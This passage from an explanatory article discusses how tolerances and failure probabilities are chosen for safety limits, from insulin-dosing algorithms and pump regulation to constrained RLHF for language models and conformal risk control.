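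Under the physician's range, the patient spent 1.02% of the time at or below 70 mg/dL, about 15 minutes a day. The new settings always reduced this, but they slightly increased the time spent above 180 mg/dL, which the limit did not cover. When Thomas and colleagues put the limit on high blood sugar instead, the algorithm returned No Solution Found in all 32 trials. They checked the 27 options, and each one either increased high blood sugar or worsened the overall score. Starting from a different and much worse range, the algorithm found settings that reduced both.

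The algorithm also needed more data to satisfy a limit on the time spent below 70 than to satisfy the original limit, probably because most readings are above 70 and so add nothing to the measure.

The results held for all ten adults in the simulator, with failure rates well below 5%. However, the simulations left out exercise, and the calculator did not account for insulin still active from earlier doses. Thomas and colleagues stress that nobody should use the algorithm on patients in its current form.

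### Current treatment as the yardstick

A relative limit doesn't require anyone to say how many lows a month are acceptable. UMass describes a version in which a medical researcher looks through past traces of a patient's blood sugar and marks those that contain a dangerous low. The algorithm then has to ensure, with high probability, that such traces do not become more frequent. The researcher has to recognise a dangerous low but doesn't need to know which settings cause one. The limit also protects individual patients because it compares each of them with their own past, whereas a trial can show that a new calculator is better on average even if it makes some patients worse.

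The limit is still a number, but it now comes from the patient's existing treatment. For the simulated adult, the limit was in effect the harm of spending about 15 minutes a day below 70 mg/dL. A patient who currently spends 8% of the day below 70 would have a limit nearly eight times as loose. Clinicians generally aim for less than 4%, or just under an hour a day. The 2019 international consensus behind that goal also recommends less than 1% of the time below 54 mg/dL, and less than 1% below 70 for older or frail people. The relative limit is therefore stricter than the 4% goal for the first patient and twice as loose for the second. Thomas and colleagues acknowledge that for some of their ten virtual adults, the algorithm only had to improve on a poor starting point.

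An absolute limit of 4% might not help the second patient. If the best available settings would reduce the lows from 8% to 5%, the algorithm would return No Solution Found, and the patient would stay at 8%. A relative limit would allow the improvement. The same difficulty arises wherever existing practice is dangerous, including when regulators compare automated cars with human drivers.

The choice of baseline matters too. The physician's range in the experiment included some dangerous settings, so an algorithm could beat the range's average just by excluding the worst ones. A single pair of settings from the middle of the range would have been harder to beat. The patient also has to spend days on the dangerous settings while the algorithm collects data.

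A relative limit also depends on the current dose being safe, and last year's dose may be wrong once a child has grown or an adult has fallen ill. A pump can't fall back on giving no insulin either, because that would endanger someone with type 1 diabetes. When the Omnipod 6, whose control algorithm FDA (2026) cleared for sale in June, loses contact with its glucose sensor for 20 minutes, it delivers basal insulin at or below the lower of two rates, one programmed in advance and the other calculated from the patient's past use.

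Repeated updates weaken the guarantee. A calculator that changed its settings every five months for ten years would make 24 changes. If each change had up to a 5% chance of increasing the lows, and the errors were independent, the chance that at least one did so could be as high as 70%. If each update also took the latest settings as its baseline, any increased rate of lows would become the new permitted level. A doctor could address both problems by keeping the original baseline and dividing δ among the planned updates.

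### Deriving an acceptable chance of harm

The baseline replaces the tolerance, but somebody still has to choose a probability. One way is to work it out from the stakes. Suppose a change of treatment brings a benefit B if it goes well and a loss H if it does harm, and the probability of harm is p. The change is worth making if the expected benefit exceeds the expected loss:

(1 − p) × B > p × H, which means p < B / (B + H)

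If the harm would be as bad as the benefit is good, any chance of harm below 50% is acceptable. As the harm grows, the acceptable chance shrinks:

| Size of the harm compared with the benefit | Highest acceptable chance of harm |
|---|---|
| Equal | 50% |
| 4 times as large | 20% |
| 19 times as large | 5% |
| 99 times as large | 1% |
| 999 times as large | 0.1% |

Someone who accepts at most a 5% chance of harm is therefore treating the harm as 19 times as important as the benefit. A doctor may find it easier to discuss that ratio with a patient than the 5% limit itself. If both agree that a bad change would be about 100 times as bad as a good one would be good, they should choose a limit of about 1% instead.

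This reasoning comes from medicine, where Pauker and Kassirer (1980), in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making*, asked when a doctor who is unsure of a diagnosis should treat, test or wait. They derived two probabilities of disease from the risks and benefits of treatment and the reliability and risks of the test. The doctor should withhold treatment below the lower probability, test first between the two, and treat without testing above the higher one.

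When no test is available, there is only one threshold, the lowest probability of disease at which treatment is worthwhile. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) gives it as 1/(1 + B/H), where B is the net benefit of treating someone who has the disease and H is the net harm of treating someone who does not. Subtracting it from one gives B/(B + H), the highest acceptable probability that the patient is healthy and the treatment only does harm.

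Djulbegovic and colleagues add a term for how bad the patient considers the treatment's side effects compared with the disease. Suppose a blood thinner causes serious bleeding in 2% of patients and prevents 80% of blood clots. If a patient thinks a bleed is as bad as a clot, the drug is worth taking when the risk of a clot is above 2.5% (2% divided by 80%). If the patient thinks a bleed is three times as bad, the risk has to be above 7.5%. Two people with the same medical facts can therefore reasonably choose different thresholds. Djulbegovic and colleagues also point out that guidelines sort patients into high, intermediate and low risk of a further clot without making clear how the cut-offs were calculated.

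Doctors have not used the model much, partly because its thresholds often looked implausibly far from the ones they applied. It also requires someone to put B and H on a common scale. The score in the insulin experiment did this for individual readings by counting a low twice as heavily as an equally distant high. If that ratio also described a whole change of treatment, the formula would allow a one-in-three chance of harm. Thomas and colleagues chose 5% without connecting it to the weights in the score.

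### Why δ is not the chance that a patient comes to harm

B/(B + H) can't simply be used as δ, because the two apply to different probabilities. In the formula, p is the chance that a particular change will harm the patient, given everything the doctor knows. The failure probability that δ limits describes the algorithm across all the datasets it might have received, as in the tumour example.

As with the universities and their grade models, the difference is largest when the algorithm seldom returns anything. Let r be the share of runs that return a real improvement. In the worst case, a share δ of runs returns harmful settings, and the rest change nothing. Using the algorithm is then worthwhile, on average, only if

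r × B > δ × H, which means δ < r × B / H

If harm counts 19 times as much as benefit and the algorithm almost always finds an improvement, δ can be close to 5%. If it finds one in only 10% of runs, δ has to be about 0.5%. A doctor with one month of a patient's data would therefore need a much smaller δ than a doctor with six months, even if both weigh harm and benefit the same way.

The formula also assumes that every failure is equally harmful, but an extra minute of low blood sugar a month and a coma each count as one failure towards δ. A doctor who worries mainly about comas would do better to set a separate limit on severe lows, with its own δ, than to reduce δ for all lows.

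### The targets that pump users can change

Automated insulin pumps already let people with diabetes adjust the balance between high and low blood sugar, by changing a target level rather than entering a probability. The pump uses glucose sensor readings to adjust the insulin and bring blood sugar towards the target. A lower target means more insulin, so the user spends less time with high blood sugar and more with low.

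Until recently, users of Insulet's Omnipod 5 could choose a target from 110 to 150 mg/dL. FDA (2025) cleared a new minimum of 100 in December, and Insulet announced the US launch of the new setting in June 2026, according to Fierce Biotech. The Omnipod 6 also allows targets from 100 to 150. Its users can also raise the target to 150 for up to 24 hours, such as during exercise, when the body responds more strongly to insulin. Users cannot set a target of 90 in either pump's automated mode, and both pumps require a prescription.

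Other systems divide the choices similarly. Tidepool Loop is an app that controls compatible pumps. Healthcare providers configure its initial settings, including its target range, and the app adds its own safety guardrails, according to Innolitics, which republishes FDA device records. Medtronic's MiniMed algorithm has built-in safeguards against delivering too much or too little insulin, in addition to the pump's settings.

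The largest set of figures on different targets comes from *Real-World Evidence of Omnipod® 5 Automated Insulin Delivery System Use*, a study of 69,902 people with type 1 diabetes. Omnipod summarises the median results by each user's average target:

| Average target (mg/dL) | Time between 70 and 180 | Time below 70 | Time below 54 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 110 | 68.8% | 1.12% | 0.19% |
| 120 | 61.3% | 0.87% | 0.15% |
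| 130–150 | 53.6% | 0.71% | 0.13% |

People with the lowest target spent about three hours and forty minutes more each day in the healthy glucose range than people with the highest targets, and about six minutes more below 70 mg/dL. But this compares different groups of people, and younger users more often had high targets, so the target may not explain the whole difference.

Figures for people who changed their target are more informative. Omnipod reports on 403 people with type 1 diabetes who lowered their target from 150 to 110. Their median time in range rose by 11.8 percentage points, nearly three hours a day, and their time below 70 rose by 0.23 points, about three minutes a day. On these figures, the lower target is better unless a minute below 70 is worse than about fifty minutes of high blood sugar. But this is the maker's own analysis and had no control group, and people who already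 had few lows may have been more willing to switch. In 58 people with type 2 diabetes, time in range rose by 10.4 points with no significant change in lows.

A randomised trial supports the same conclusion. In it, 72 users of a competing system, Control-IQ, spent two weeks on its standard glucose range of 112.5–160 mg/dL and two weeks on a lower range of 90–130 mg/dL, in random order. Their time between 70 and 180 mg/dL increased more on the lower range, and nobody had a severe episode of low blood glucose.

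For the new target of 100, Omnipod relies on a simulation, which predicted 2.5 percentage points more time in range than at 110. The simulation may be optimistic, because it implies a gain of about 18 points from lowering the target from 150 to 110, while real users gained 12.

Many users don't choose the lowest target, 110. Omnipod examined about 103,000 users who spent less than 70% of their time in range, and 53% had an average target other than 110. The company presents this to doctors as an opportunity for improvement. Some of these users may have kept an old setting, but others, or their parents, may fear low blood sugar enough to accept much more time with high blood sugar.

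### The regulator's comparison

FDA also relies on a relative limit. In December 2019, it placed automated insulin controllers in class II, its middle category of risk, with special requirements. One of them, as Innolitics reprints the rule, is "data demonstrating appropriate, as determined by FDA, clinical performance". FDA therefore judges how much low blood sugar is acceptable. A maker generally has to show that a new version is as safe and effective as a device already on the market before selling it. Insulet compared the simulated performance of the Omnipod 5 at a target of 100 with real users' results at 110, and later compared the Omnipod 6 with the Omnipod 5.

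A randomised trial compared the two pumps. According to the summary published by the FDA, 132 people with type 1 or type 2 diabetes used each pump for four weeks, in random order, at its lowest target. Time below 70 and time below 54 were no worse on the Omnipod 6, within the trial's margins, and time in range was better. Because the new pump had both a new algorithm and a lower target, the trial cannot separate their effects. Nobody had a severe low, including during a further four to six weeks on the Omnipod 6. But participants used the Omnipod 6 for at most 25 person-years in total, which is too little to rule out one severe low per person every eight years or so.

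The investigators allowed the new pump up to 3 percentage points more time below 70 and 0.75 points more below 54. These margins are wide. A typical Omnipod 5 user with a target of 110 spends 1.12% of the time below 70, so an increase of nearly 3 points would almost quadruple that time, to about the clinical goal of 4%. If each new pump could be slightly worse than the last, the total increase could become large over several generations, although the Omnipod 6 results show no sign of this.

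Thomas and colleagues allowed no increase in low blood sugar, but it is very hard to prove that new settings meet this limit. If the new settings were exactly as safe as the old ones, at most 5% of trials would show with 95% confidence that they were no worse. To pass reliably, they have to be clearly better. A regulator who wants to approve pumps that are only as good as existing ones has to allow some margin, and somebody then has to decide how many extra minutes of low blood sugar a day it should permit.

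## Training a language model to a harm budget

Low blood sugar can be limited by counting minutes below 70 mg/dL, but harm in a chatbot's answers has no comparable unit. One answer may insult somebody, while another may reveal a home address or explain how to make a weapon. Researchers have therefore trained a second model to give every answer a harm score, and set a limit on the chatbot's average score. Nobody designed the scale for these scores, but a company using this method still has to choose a number on it.

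A language model writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word or part of a word. After training on a large body of text and on examples of good answers, it is usually trained further with *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). People compare two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. A *reward model* learns from these choices to score answers. The language model then writes new answers, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring ones more likely. A penalty for moving too far from the starting model discourages answers that score well but read badly.

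A single score has to cover both helpfulness and harmlessness, even when they conflict. If someone asks how to become a serial killer, the more helpful answer is the more harmful one. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) had crowdworkers rank answers separately for helpfulness and harmlessness, and label each answer safe or harmful using 14 categories of harm. The workers agreed 69% of the time on helpfulness and 67% on safety, compared with 62% when they gave one overall ranking.

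The helpfulness rankings trained a reward model, and the harmlessness rankings and labels trained a *cost model*, which scores harm. The language model's training then had this goal:

maximise average helpfulness, subject to average harm ≤ τ

Here τ is the tolerance. The algorithm subtracts λ times the harm score from the helpfulness score. It raises λ while average harm is over the limit and lowers it when harm is under. This λ, the *Lagrange multiplier*, has the same role as the penalty weight in the grade experiments, but the algorithm adjusts it, so the user doesn't have to guess a value. Dai and colleagues also tried seven fixed weights from 0.01 to 100. The extreme weights sacrificed one goal to the other, and even the middle ones did worse than the adjustable λ.

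Over three rounds of training, the share of test answers that crowdworkers labelled harmful fell from 53.08% to 2.45%, and human judges found the answers more helpful. The tolerance was 0 in the first round and −3 in the other two. Dai and colleagues list these values with the learning rates and other technical settings.

### Adding a failure probability

Safe RLHF estimates average harm from samples of answers, so a lucky sample can make a model look safer than it is. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues, 2025) combines Safe RLHF with the Seldonian procedure used for the grades. In the resulting method, High-Confidence Safe RLHF, the user sets both τ and a failure probability δ.

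Training uses a deliberately pessimistic constraint:

average harm + K × (standard deviation of harm) ≤ τ

K increases as δ decreases. The finished model then undergoes the same kind of safety test as the grade models, with a t-test margin, on 4,000 prompts kept out of training. If it fails, the user may go back to the starting model.

The training constraint is much stricter than the test. At δ = 0.1, the test's margin on 4,000 prompts is about 0.02 standard deviations. With batches of 128 answers, the formula for K gives a training margin of about half a standard deviation. If harm scores have a standard deviation of 5 points, a user who sets τ = 0 gets a model trained to average about −2.5, although a model averaging −0.2 would pass the test about nine times in ten. The large margin makes rejection unlikely, but the user gets a stricter limit than they asked for.

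The published algorithm also appears to contain a mistake. It compares the test result with zero without first subtracting τ, so a model averaging −5 would pass even if the user had set τ to −9. The definition of the constraint does subtract τ, and anyone who uses the method should check that their code does too.

To check the guarantee, Chittepu and colleagues ran 30 trials with a small model at τ = 0 and δ = 0.1, each on 1,000 prompts resampled from their data. No trial returned a model over the limit. Thirty trials without a failure show with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 9.5%, just under the permitted 10%. Showing that it was below 1% would take about 300 such trials. All 30 candidates passed the safety test, so the trials never showed the test rejecting a model that was over the limit.

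They also compared High-Confidence Safe RLHF with Safe RLHF at limits of 0, −4, −7, −9 and −12, this time with a larger model and 72,000 training prompts. Both methods met the first three limits, but only High-Confidence Safe RLHF met −9 and −12. They acknowledge that this single trial cannot establish how often Safe RLHF fails. They argue that users cannot reliably know in advance which limits Safe RLHF will meet.

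The extra caution did not visibly reduce helpfulness. On 100 new prompts, an OpenAI model acting as judge rated the new method's answers more helpful 55 times and Safe RLHF's 30 times, with 15 ties. It rated the new method's answers less harmful 46 times and Safe RLHF's 29 times. Some of the gain may come from the optimisation algorithm, which also differs from the original Safe RLHF's.

### The price of a stricter limit

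For any given model and method, a limit that changes the model's behaviour must cost some helpfulness, and λ measures how much. Let H(τ) be the best helpfulness score achievable with average harm at or below τ. (The score includes the penalty for moving away from the starting model.) At the optimum, the training goal equals

H(τ) = helpfulness − λ × (average harm − τ)

If the limit is binding, average harm equals τ and the last term is zero. Now loosen the limit by a small amount Δ. The expression rises by λΔ. The best model will change slightly too, but this adds almost nothing, because the old model was already at the peak. So

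H(τ + Δ) ≈ H(τ) + λΔ

and λ is the helpfulness gained for each unit by which the user loosens the limit. Economists call this a shadow price.

Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, measured this price at several limits. Their method leaves the language model unchanged. It generates 20 answers to each prompt and picks the one with the highest value of helpfulness minus λ times harm. For one Llama model, the results were:

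| Limit on average harm (τ) | Price of harm (λ) | Average harm reached |
|---|---|---|
| −3.00 | 0 | −3.50 |
| −3.50 | 0.07 | −3.64 |
| −3.75 | 0.27 | −3.89 |
| −4.00 | 0.61 | −4.13 |
| −4.25 | 1.66 | −4.38 |
| −4.50 | 17.4 | −4.52 |
| −5.00 | – | limit out of reach |

A limit of −3 on the average harm score does not reduce helpfulness, because always picking the most helpful answer already gives an average of −3.5. Below −3.5, the loss of helpfulness grows steeply as the limit tightens. Tightening the limit from −4 to −4.25 should reduce helpfulness by between 0.15 and 0.42 points, and tightening it again to −4.5 should reduce it by a further 0.42 to 4.3 points.

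The weight λ on harm affects which answers people see. Suppose answer A has a helpfulness of 2.0 and a harm score of −3, while answer B has 1.5 and −4. B is half a point less helpful but one point less harmful, so the method picks it only if λ is above 0.5. At a harm limit of −3.75, λ is 0.27 and the method picks A. At a limit of −4, λ is 0.61 and the method picks B, because B's total is 3.94 and A's is 3.83.

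Someone who sets the limit at −4.25 is therefore treating a point of harm as 1.66 times as important as a point of helpfulness, whether they mean to or not. The algorithm has computed this weight, λ, by the time it finishes, so it could show the user the weight next to the limit. A user who saw that a limit of −4.5 implied a weight of 17 might well loosen the limit.

Other methods set the penalty directly. *BSO* (2026) subtracts a constant penalty from the score of every answer labelled unsafe. As the penalty grows without limit, this becomes a strict ban, because no amount of helpfulness can make up for an unsafe answer. Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, penalise only average harm above the limit. They prove that the optimal model exceeds the limit by at most a chosen amount if the penalty weight is at least the highest possible helpfulness score divided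 by that amount. With helpfulness scores from 0 to 10 and a permitted excess of 0.1, this guarantee requires a weight of at least 100. In practice they use a moderate weight.

### What zero means on a learned scale

To choose τ sensibly, a user has to know what the harm scores mean. The cost model learns from comparisons through the Bradley–Terry formula:

Pr(people judge A more harmful than B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(harm of A − harm of B))

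If A scores one point higher than B, people should judge A more harmful 73% of the time, rising to 88% for two points and 98% for four. But the formula uses only the difference between scores, so adding 5 to every score would not change how well they fit the comparisons. Because people compare answers to the same prompt, the scores for each prompt could also shift by a different amount without changing the fit. Comparisons alone therefore do not determine where zero lies, or what an average of −4 across many prompts means.

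Safe RLHF uses crowdworkers' labels to set the zero point of its cost model, which learns to score answers labelled harmful above zero and those labelled safe below it. Dai and colleagues describe this as comparing each answer with an imaginary one exactly on the boundary between safe and harmful. In effect, the researchers who wrote the 14 harm categories and the 70 people who applied them chose the zero point. One category is "Controversial Topics, Politics", and a company that wants its chatbot to discuss elections might draw the boundary elsewhere.

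High-Confidence Safe RLHF trains the cost model on comparisons alone, without the labels, because Chittepu and colleagues object that the label terms artificially push the scores of harmful and harmless answers apart. In their results, they still count answers that score above zero as harmful. Without the labels, neither that boundary nor a tolerance of −9 has a clear justification.

In the work that followed, for the method that picks among 20 answers, Chittepu and colleagues set the harm limit τ at −4 for the Llama model, because its average harm was already low, and at 0.8 for a Qwen model, because it needed a more permissive limit. They defend the choice as principled because λ rises steadily as the limit tightens and the method meets every achievable limit. This is good evidence that the control works, but it doesn't show that −4 is an acceptable amount of harm.

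The zero line between safe and unsafe scores can end up in the wrong place even with labels. Pandit and colleagues point out that k answers to a prompt produce k labels but k(k − 1)/2 comparisons, so five answers give five labels and ten comparisons. When both answers in a pair are safe, the comparison pushes up the score of the less safe one. In a worked example with five answers, a safe one ends up above zero. They also found that Safe RLHF's cost model reacted to alarming words. It gave an unsafe score to a reply telling a novelist that nobody can realistically pick a lock without a lockpick.

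Their remedy is to train the cost model only on safe and unsafe labels and have it output a score from 0 to 1. If the scores match real frequencies, an average of 0.05 means about one answer in twenty is unsafe, which a user can understand. But comparisons are useful too. When Dai and colleagues replaced their cost model with a safety classifier's score during training, harmlessness improved much less. The two results are compatible if comparisons are better for teaching the language model and labels are better for setting the limit.

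In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference*, Li, Ruan and Geng (2026) also found that, in robot-control tasks, harm scores learned from comparisons can make an unsafe system appear to meet its limit. Two sets of scores can rank every outcome identically and still have different averages. Real harms often include a few extreme cases, since a robot that has hit one obstacle is likely to hit another, but learned scores tend to spread out symmetrically, so their average can be too low. Li and colleagues use safety labels to set the zero point, and train the cost model to score unsafe outcomes well above it.

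### Rare and severe harms

The average score can meet the limit even when some answers are seriously harmful and every score is accurate. Suppose 90 answers in 100 score −6 and the other ten score +10. The average is −4.4, which meets a limit of −4, but one answer in ten is far into the harmful range. Dai and colleagues originally wanted every answer to score zero or less. They limited the average instead because reinforcement learning cannot easily guarantee a result for every possible answer, and they used a stricter limit to make harmful answers less likely.

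*Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024) uses the term "safety compensation" for very safe answers offsetting harmful ones. In its experiments, about a third of the answers in each batch were still unsafe near the end of training with Safe RLHF. The paper's own method prevents this offsetting by counting only harm above zero, and only a few answers per batch remained unsafe.

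Another approach uses the average over the worst answers, a measure called *conditional value-at-risk*. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a version of RLHF that improves the average reward of the worst fraction α of answers. (Here α is a share of answers, not a tolerance.) In the example above, the worst tenth has an average harm of +10, so a limit on that average would expose the problem. The user has to choose both the limit and the share of answers that counts as the worst.

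In *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) compare the new model's harm scores with the starting model's at every percentile and require a minimum total improvement. The user can give more weight to the worst percentiles. They suggest that a medical service might want almost no harmful answers, while a general assistant could be more permissive. As with the insulin doses, a relative limit avoids part of the scale problem, because a constant added to every score cancels out. The total counts only improvements, so some percentiles could in principle get worse. They report that these reversals usually shrink towards zero by the end of training.

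The results show a trade-off between average harm and the worst cases. The cost model rated 93% of Safe RLHF's answers as safe, compared with 97% for the version that concentrated on the worst outcomes. That version's worst scores also improved, but its average harm was higher than Safe RLHF's and it lost more of the helpfulness comparisons. Two other versions were less safe than Safe RLHF, with 92% for the one with equal weights and 88% for one that focused on a single percentile. On HarmBench, a set of hostile prompts not used in training, the version focused on the worst outcomes beat Safe RLHF in 29% of comparisons and lost 25%, a gap smaller than the variation between runs. Two versions with gentler weights did somewhat better, winning 28% and 30% and losing 20% and 21%.

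### What the failure probability leaves out

The δ in High-Confidence Safe RLHF covers only the chance that the held-out prompts are unrepresentative. With 4,000 prompts, the sampling error is small. If harm scores have a standard deviation of 5 points, tightening δ from 10% to 1% raises the test's margin from about 0.10 to 0.18 points. δ doesn't cover errors in the cost model, which could be much larger. When Dai and colleagues tested their combined cost model, it correctly identified the more harmful of two answers 70% of the time and correctly classified answers as safe or harmful 86% of the time.

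High-Confidence Safe RLHF also uses the same cost model for training and for the safety test. If that model misses some kind of harm, training can make the harm more common and the test won't detect it. Tightening the limit by raising λ from 0 to above its calibrated value also barely changed the ratings that a different judge, an OpenAI model, gave to answers picked from sets of 20. Chittepu and colleagues reply that this judge tends to merge helpfulness and harmlessness into a single impression of quality. Its helpfulness and harmlessness ratings had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the specialised scoring models. This explanation is plausible, but it leaves the specialised models' scores as the main evidence that the limit reduced harm.

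*Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment* (2025) calibrates machine scores against human ratings to correct for differences between the two. It then limits the average of the worst outcomes, with a guarantee that holds for finite samples.

A company could also run the safety test on human labels. If people labelled all 4,000 held-out answers, the user could set a limit such as "at most 5% harmful". By Hoeffding's inequality, the margin at δ = 0.1 would be about 1.7 percentage points, so a model with 3% of its answers labelled harmful would pass. The limit would be easy to understand, and mistakes by the cost model could no longer let a harmful model through. However, the company would have to pay for 4,000 new labels for every candidate model, and the result would still depend on what the labellers consider harmful.

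Even this test would apply only to prompts like those in the sample. Chittepu and colleagues state that their guarantee assumes the same mix of prompts in training and in use. They acknowledge that harmful requests may become more common and that people may reword them to get past the model's training, but leave this problem to future work. A company could repeat the test on recent prompts, but people trying to defeat the limit can reword their requests again after each test. Dai and colleagues recommend additional checks before and after the model answers, which content filters perform.

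## Choosing the tolerance after the system has been trained

A company that builds a harm limit into training has to train the model again whenever it changes the limit. It takes less computation to train once, leave an adjustable setting on the finished system, and use fresh data to find a setting that keeps harm within the tolerance. A user could then ask for a different tolerance every day. But this also makes it easy to try several tolerances and keep the one with the most attractive results, which can invalidate the guarantee that harm stays within the chosen tolerance.

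### Calibrating a setting on fresh cases

The standard method is *conformal risk control*, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues published in 2024. It requires a trained system with an adjustable level of caution and a *calibration set*, a collection of cases with known right answers that were not used in training. The user chooses a tolerance α for the average loss, where the loss is a number measuring the harm in a single case.

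For the tumour classifier, the setting is the cut-off score, which is cautious when low and bold when high. The loss is 1 for a missed cancer and 0 otherwise. Given a calibration set of n cancers, the hospital chooses the boldest cut-off for which

(missed cancers in the calibration set + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

The extra 1 in the numerator counts the next patient as a miss, because that patient's result is not yet known. Bai and Ramdas (2026), in *A uniform improvement to conformal risk control via a generalization of e-closure*, treat this as a budget in which the losses on all n + 1 cases may total at most (n + 1)α. With 999 cancers and a tolerance of 1%, the budget is ten misses. One is reserved for the next patient, so the cut-off may miss at most nine of the 999.

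To see why this works, suppose the hospital could also see the next patient's result. It could then pick the least cautious cut-off that misses at most ten of the 1,000 cancers. If the order of the cases carries no information, which statisticians call *exchangeability*, the next patient is equally likely to be any of the 1,000, so the chance of a miss is at most 1%. The hospital cannot see that result, so it counts the next patient as a miss. Its cut-off is therefore always at least as cautious, and because a more cautious cut-off never misses more cancers, the chance of a miss is still at most 1%.

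If no cut-off fits the budget, the hospital has to use the most cautious setting, which flags every tumour. This happens whenever the calibration set is too small. If the tolerance is 0.1% and the set has fewer than 999 cancers, the miss reserved for the next patient alone exceeds the budget.

The rule often gives the user slightly more safety than they asked for. Bai and Ramdas tested it on an image classifier that outputs a set of possible labels, using 50 calibration images and a tolerance of 15%. The average error was 14.21%. Their refinement uses the remaining tolerance, which raised the average error to 14.95% and cut the average set from 10.77 labels to 8.92.

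The argument fails when a more cautious setting can do more harm. Suppose a filter deletes the claims in a medical answer to which a model assigns the lowest confidence, and the loss is the share of the remaining claims that are false. If an answer has one true claim and one false claim, and the false one has the higher confidence, a stricter filter deletes the true claim first, which raises the false share from 50% to 100%.

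Prinster and colleagues extend the method to such losses by searching in the opposite direction, from the safest setting towards bolder ones, and stopping before the first that breaks the limit. The average loss can then exceed α by at most K × ε, where K is how steeply the loss can change with the setting, and ε is how far the chosen setting typically moves when one calibration case replaces another. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) also relies on this kind of stability.

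### Mixing a safe policy with a bold one

Some systems have no cut-off to adjust. In a program that designs proteins, for example, no setting changes whether a laboratory can make a given protein. Conformal Policy Control, the main method of Prinster and colleagues, therefore changes how often the system takes each action by adjusting its *policy*, the rule that gives every possible action a probability.

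The method starts from a safe policy, whose average harm is already within the tolerance, and an optimised policy, which somebody has trained for performance without knowing whether it is safe. For each action, the *likelihood ratio* is its probability under the optimised policy divided by its probability under the safe one. The method puts a cap, β, on this ratio. An action's new probability is proportional to the smaller of

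- its probability under the optimised policy
- β times its probability under the safe policy

Take an invented system with three actions, of which only C ever does harm, and does so half the time:

| Action | Safe policy | Optimised policy | Likelihood ratio | Capped at β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 20% | 0.29 | 40% |
| B | 25% | 20% | 0.8 | 40% |
| C | 5% | 60% | 12 | 20% |
| Average harm | 2.5% | 30% | | 10% |

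For C, twice the safe probability is 10%, which is less than 60%, so C gets 10%. A and B stay at 20% each. The three add up to 50%, so doubling them gives the last column. A cap of 12 or more would leave the optimised policy unchanged, and a cap of 0.28 would give exactly the safe policy.

The system can estimate the harm at each cap from records of the safe policy alone. At β = 2, it would choose C four times as often as the safe policy did, so each past use of C counts four times. If the safe policy took 1,000 actions and C did harm in 25 of them, the weighted harm is 100. As in ordinary conformal risk control, the method then adds an imaginary worst case, here a harmful action with a weight of 4, so the estimate is 104/1,004, or 10.4%. The method raises β in steps and stops before the estimate exceeds α, so a user who set a tolerance of 10% would get a cap slightly below 2.

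The system can choose actions by *rejection sampling*, which draws an action from the optimised policy and accepts or discards it at random, with probabilities that produce the right mixture. At β = 2 it would accept every A and B but only one C in six, discarding half of the draws on average, so a stricter limit takes more computing time. Different users can apply different tolerances to the same two policies without retraining.

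The user still has to know that the safe policy is safe enough. Prinster and colleagues accept any baseline whose risk the user is willing to tolerate, so the justification again rests on existing practice, as with the insulin doses. Their guarantee also allows average harm to exceed the limit α. If harm per action runs from 0 to 1 and α is 0.2, the excess can be up to 0.8 × ε, where ε is now the typical relative change in β when one calibration record replaces another. A typical change of 5% would therefore allow an average of 24%. The exact weights also take too much computation over many rounds, so the experiments used approximations that the theorem does not strictly cover.

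### Answers, datasets and molecules

Prinster and colleagues tested the false-claims filter on medical answers written by GPT-3.5 Turbo. Another model had split the answers into claims, and each claim came with a label based on reference answers. Averaged over 25 random splits of the data, the share of false claims stayed at or below the target at every tolerance they tried. The filter also kept at least as many true claims as two older methods, and often many more. One of those methods, Learn Then Test, deletes more because it offers a high-probability guarantee.

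The second experiment was on *active learning*, in which a program chooses which examples to learn from next. The most informative examples tend to be unusual, and Prinster and colleagues made these likely to be off limits. They used data on robot arms, aircraft wings and healthcare use, with a tolerance of 0.2. Conformal Policy Control kept violations at that level while the program's prediction error fell, in some cases lower than it did without any limit.

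In the third, a small language model with 14 million parameters designed sequences of 32 symbols for an artificial problem that imitates the design of biological molecules. Without a limit, more than 80% of its proposals were soon infeasible. Limits above 0.6 slightly improved the results, probably because the program wasted fewer tests on infeasible sequences.

A moderate limit can therefore gain at least as much performance as it loses, but these cases are favourable. An infeasible molecule hurts nobody but wastes a test, so avoiding it partly serves both safety and performance. A tolerance above 0.6 also allows more than six in ten proposals to fail. A limit has no such side benefit when the harmful action is useful to the user, as when a chatbot answers a dangerous question well.

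### An average over many uses, or assurance about one system

Conformal risk control limits average harm over repeated calibrations, whereas the grade predictor had a high-probability guarantee about the trained model. Suppose many hospitals each calibrate the tumour classifier on 999 cancers with a tolerance of 1%, and no two tumours get the same score. The average miss rate across hospitals is 1%, but about 46% of hospitals get a cut-off that misses more than 1% of cancers. Most of these are only slightly over, but about one in twenty of all hospitals misses more than 1.6%.

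To be 95% confident of staying within the 1% tolerance, a hospital would have to choose a cut-off that missed at most four of the 999 calibration cancers instead of nine, and it would flag more benign tumours as a result. For a tolerance of 0.1%, conformal risk control requires at least 999 calibration cancers with none missed, while 95% confidence requires about 3,000.

The average guarantee suits someone whose harms add up over many calibrations, such as a company that supplies hundreds of hospitals or recalibrates every week, because calibrations that allow too much harm are offset by others that allow less. A hospital that calibrates once and keeps the result for ten years has more reason to want the high-probability guarantee, because all its patients face the same cut-off and don't benefit if another hospital's calibration turns out better. A regulator licensing a single system is in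 the same position.

Prinster and colleagues say that their average is natural for deciding whether to deploy a policy across a population, but less informative about a particular action in a particular situation. The high-probability version has the same weakness. A miss rate of 1% could consist of 0.5% for most patients and 10.5% for one patient in twenty. Selection can make this worse, because the error rate among cases picked out for attention can be far above the overall rate, as *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains. A doctor who relies on the classifier only for puzzling scans should not assume a 1% miss rate on those scans.

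### Moving the limit after seeing the cost

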